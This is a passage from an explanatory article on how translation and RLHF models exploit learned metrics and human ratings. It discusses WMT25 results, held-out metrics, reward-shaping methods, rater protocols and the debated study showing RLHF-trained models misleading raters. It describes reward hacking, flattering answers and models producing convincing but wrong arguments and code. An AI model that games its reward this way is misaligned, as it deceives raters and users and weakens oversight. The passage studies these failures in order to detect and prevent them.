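The rankings changed even more for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic metrics, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. Command A rose from 15th in the automatic ranking to 2nd in the human one, with a rating of 74.0. The main problem was probably dialect. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and metrics such as COMETKiwi take no input specifying the language or dialect the user wants. GEMBA's prompt does name the target language, and the five systems that GPT-4.1 scored highest with it were also the five that people rated highest, though in a different order.

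### Scoring with a metric not used in training

Researchers who train on one metric often report a second, held-out metric as a check. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, anyone who looked at COMET as well as BLEURT would have noticed the hotel reviews immediately.

The check is much weaker if the two metrics are related. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together during training. BLEURT and BERTScore both use BERT, and COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa. In their experiments, training on COMET raised UniTE by 11% and lowered BLEU by 15%. Only human ratings could show whether the translations became better while using different words from the reference, or whether COMET and UniTE miss the same errors.

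The WMT25 scores of two systems show how a held-out metric can mislead:

| Metric | Czech: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Czech: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Estonian: Shy-hunyuan-MT | Estonian: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XCOMET | 0.639 | 0.574 | 0.628 | 0.590 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| MetricX (closer to 0 is better) | -5.5 | -6.2 | -7.3 | -8.0 |
| GEMBA with Command A | 83.7 | 83.8 | 78.8 | 74.1 |
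| GEMBA with GPT-4.1 | 89.4 | 91.5 | 87.8 | 90.7 |
| Human rating | 87.1 | 88.7 | 70.3 | 78.8 |

Shy-hunyuan-MT's reported rewards included a larger version of XCOMET but not MetricX, which is built on a different pretrained model. MetricX still scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above Gemini in both languages, while people scored Gemini higher, by more than eight points for Estonian. One likely reason is that developers trained both metrics on ratings from earlier WMT rounds. If those ratings contain few examples of some kind of error, both metrics may fail to penalize it.

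GEMBA with GPT-4.1 agreed with the human raters in both languages. It hasn't learned from WMT ratings the way XCOMET has, so its errors may be less similar to XCOMET's. But Shy-hunyuan-MT was trained on GEMBA with another judge, and GEMBA with Command A gave that system a clearly higher score for Estonian.

The same caution applies to the XCOMET gains that Feng and colleagues got by training on COMETKiwi, since the two metrics are close relatives.

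### Changing the reward during training

A team can also try to make the reward itself harder to exploit. Three recent methods, MO-GRPO, RIVAL and GRRM, do this in different ways.

MO-GRPO deals with combined rewards. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards and then standardizes the sum within each group of outputs. If two rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ within the group, the correlation between the standardized sum and the first reward is

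$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}.$$

Suppose a quality metric varies by 0.05 within a group and a readability score varies by 0.5. If both have a weight of 1, their sum has a correlation of 0.10 with quality and 0.995 with readability, so the model learns almost entirely from readability. MO-GRPO standardizes each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. This prevents one reward from dominating because of its scale, but it doesn't make either reward more accurate.

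RIVAL updates the reward model while the translation model is training. A fixed reward model is trained on older systems' translations, so it becomes less reliable as the new system's output changes. RIVAL alternates between training the reward model to distinguish stronger translations from the current model's weaker ones and training the translation model on the updated reward. A trick like the hotel text should stop working once the reward model has been trained on examples of it labelled as bad. Each update adds new evidence about quality if people compare the new outputs, but if the procedure simply assumes that one source of translations is better, the system may learn to imitate that source, including its faults.

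GRRM scores a group of candidate translations together instead of one at a time. GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group, and a metric that scores each candidate separately may give several good translations almost the same score. A model that is given all the candidates at once can compare the exact words where they differ.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for relative scoring in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. They used several methods to rank eight translations of each WMT25 source text, then compared the rankings with human ratings. The best learned metric had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.05 for English to Chinese and 0.09 for English to Russian, where 0 is chance. Language models that compared the translations two at a time reached 0.23 and 0.31. For Russian, GPT-5.4 picked the best translation 36% of the time,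 compared with 12.5% for random choice.

Wu and colleagues conclude that traditional metrics completely fail at this task. Their test was unusually hard for the metrics, because the translations came from different systems, some of which had trained on the same or similar metrics. The metrics might do better at ranking several outputs of one model. The experiment also changed the type of model along with the method, since the judges that compared translations were large general-purpose models and the metrics were much smaller, specialized ones. Comparisons can also depend on the order of the translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning changed its verdict on about half of the pairs when Wu and colleagues reversed the order, so they counted both orders.

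One entry to WMT26 used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose among translations by GPT-5.4 and by Gemini 3.5 Flash itself. An automatic ranking based on similar judges would probably overrate this system, just as XCOMET overrated systems trained on XCOMET. WMT planned to avoid the problem in 2026 by having people rate every system except obviously broken ones and by not releasing preliminary automatic results.

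Direct Quality Optimization, presented in the 2025 *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, uses a learned quality-estimation model in place of human preferences and trains the translation model to favor the outputs that score better. Its developers confirmed the improvement with human evaluation and also reported gains in languages left out of this training. A trick specific to certain words or phrases in one language would be unlikely to help in others, so the model had probably learned something more general about translating well.

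## What human ratings leave out

Human ratings have been the standard in every comparison so far, but different groups of raters can rank the same translations very differently. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected new ratings for translations from the 2020 round of WMT, some of them by people. Crowd workers scored each segment from 0 to 6, the scale that Google's raters had used in 2016. One group of professional translators used the same scale. Another group marked up to five errors per segment under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), where a minor error usually cost 1 point, a major one 5 and a hopelessly garbled segment 25. These are some of the results for English to German:

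| Translation | WMT's place, of 10 | Crowd workers | Professionals | Marked errors (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human B | 1 | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine | 3 | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Weakest machine | 8 | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked the linguists' free paraphrase of an existing translation last, while both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation system. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easy to rate. The two middle columns use the same scale, so comparing them shows the effect of the raters. The gap between the best and worst averages is 0.46 points for the crowd workers and 1.84 for the professionals.

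In WMT's Chinese-to-English evaluation, crowd workers compared each output with a reference translation instead of the source text. They ranked the human translation last of nine, but it had the fewest marked errors, with an error score of 3.62 against 5.03 for the best machine. The crowd workers' ranking and the ranking by error score agreed on 18 of the 36 pairs of translations, no better than chance. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that a 2018 claim that machines had matched people at this task also relied on crowd workers.

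Almost all the automatic metrics in the 2020 contest agreed better with the marked errors than WMT's human ratings did. So when a metric disagrees with raters, some of the disagreement can be due to the raters' mistakes.

### From scores to marked errors

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how WMT has changed its rating protocol several times. At first, raters scored adequacy and fluency separately. From 2008 they ranked competing translations, but a ranking shows only which translation is better, not by how much. In 2017 WMT switched to direct assessment, a single score from 0 to 100. These scores show the size of a difference but not the reason for it, and they vary a lot from rater to rater.

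Annotators using MQM, which WMT has used to test metrics since 2021, mark specific errors, but turning these into a score requires weights. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with separating the systems. They didn't ask whether readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

Kocmi and colleagues' error span annotation, which WMT25 used for most language pairs, leaves out MQM's error types but adds an overall score. It took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. To check whether raters were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words. Raters using error span annotation scored the damaged version lower 86% of the time but marked the random words only 56% of the time. With MQM, the figures were 78% and 76%.

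The choice of raters can affect the results more than the protocol does. Kocmi and colleagues' MQM raters marked 0.53 errors per segment, while an earlier group marked 3.37 in the same translations. Yet the two groups ordered 95% of system pairs the same way. Raters can miss most errors and still rank systems well if they miss a similar share for each system.

### Random and systematic error

As in the earlier model of metric scores, a rating's error consists of a bias $b$, which all the raters share for a given kind of output, and a random part with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent ratings has an expected squared error of

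$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Collecting more ratings reduces only the random error in the scores. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average. If the errors are normally distributed, an average difference of 17 points implies that a single rating has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 15 points. Averaging 25 ratings reduces that to 3 points.

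Training can amplify a bias that raters share, while their random errors mostly cancel out in the average that the reward model learns. With a divergence penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the output's reward, and rescales. If raters give flattering answers $\delta$ more reward than equally good plain ones, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Suppose the reward is the share of raters who approve, which is 55% for flattering answers and 50% for plain ones, so $\delta = 0.05$. If 1% of the starting model's answers are flattering, the share rises to 2.7% with $\beta = 0.05$ and to 60% with $\beta = 0.01$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the conditions under which such a bias in preference data changes a model's behavior.

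### When approval rises without correctness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured its effects on tasks with known answers, so they could compare correctness with human approval.

In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on users' votes between chatbot answers. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest of the available tests. This imitated human raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program counted as correct only if it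 passed all the available tests, an average of 34.

For each task, people judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing whether each output came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The ten programming students had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
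| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the outputs had become more convincing but were still wrong. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and raters found its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The students even spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

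More raters wouldn't have helped. Suppose each rater independently approves any wrong answer with a probability of 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. A majority of 101 raters would then approve a wrong answer about a quarter of the time before training and almost always after.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original study's code. The reward models for the question task did not receive the passage, so they couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The software also cut the passages so short that the model lacked the information needed for 86% to 88% of the questions. In a rerun with the general reward model, they fixed both problems, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they restored the two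 problems but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

In a reply included in the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long texts either. They add that many developers cut inputs short. But the paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and mentioned neither choice.

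The critique greatly weakens the paper as evidence about ordinary RLHF. But people did approve more wrong answers, so the results still show what can happen when a reward can't detect correctness and the model has little chance of answering correctly. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

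*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that answered a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet with "That's incredibly powerful." *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test about political neutrality, vague qualifiers increased by about 10%, empty rhetoric by 6%, and unverified claims and true but misleading statements by about 4% each.

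### Better raters and better tools

Developers can pay for slower ratings to catch errors that quick ones miss. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) hired 13 professional translators to rate English-to-Russian translations from WMT24 without time pressure. The translators spent a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and marked 4.66 errors, while the original raters spent 34 seconds and marked 0.65. The translators found 90% of the errors the original raters had marked, but the original raters had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. The translators' overall scores separated the eight translations into seven statistically distinct groups, compared with two for the original scores.

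According to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), WMT24's raters were also professional translators, so time may explain more of the difference than qualifications do. When Popov and colleagues also had less specialized raters use WMT's protocol, those raters spent 2.5 minutes and marked 3.34 errors per segment, which again suggests that the protocol was not the main problem.

When the less specialized group rated everything three times, the averages became more stable, but the human translation stayed third. The experts ranked it first overall, by less than a tenth of a point. Their overall score averaged accuracy and fluency, while the other group's instructions emphasized meaning. The experts ranked the human translation first for fluency but behind two machine systems for accuracy. More accuracy ratings don't measure how fluent a translation is or how much fluency its reader wants.

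Better procedures can also help. Zouhar and colleagues showed raters three translations of the same text at once instead of one. This cut the time per segment from 78 to 54 seconds and the average disagreement between raters from 20 to 17 points. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass over existing error marks improves ratings even when raters are experts. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that a program built on language models detected errors as well as expert raters, at about a twentieth of the cost.

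These studies give strong evidence that developers can improve ratings. They give less evidence that the better ratings would stay reliable when used for training, because they didn't train systems on the improved ratings and then check the result. Also, if raters rely on a program to mark errors, a system that learns to make errors the program misses could get them past the raters too.

### Checking the ratings

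Developers can test ratings against correctness, as Wen and colleagues did, but that study's measure of correctness also came from people. Three to five readers with no time limit decided the right answers to questions about the passages, and people wrote the tests for the programs. A program with a bug that no test triggered would count as correct.

Another option is to test whether a text is useful. Freitag and colleagues mention a method in which readers fill gaps in a reference translation, using the machine translation as a hint. This measures whether the machine translation conveys the missing information, but not whether anyone would enjoy reading it. In 2026, WMT moved closer to users' wishes by adding instructions on how to translate each text (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*). Raters can then judge a translation against these instructions, though they can leave out things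 that a real user would care about.

Each check measures what somebody wanted, and none is free of error. At WMT25 the human ranking took precedence over the automatic one, but raters who worked more slowly might have produced a different human ranking. An imperfect check is still useful if it catches errors that the rating misses. The answer key exposed wrong answers that 70% of raters approved, and it could do so because it was not part of the reward. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, which made the models more accurate and much less misleading when they were wrong. After training on correctness, though, developers need another held-out check, as they do with learned metrics.
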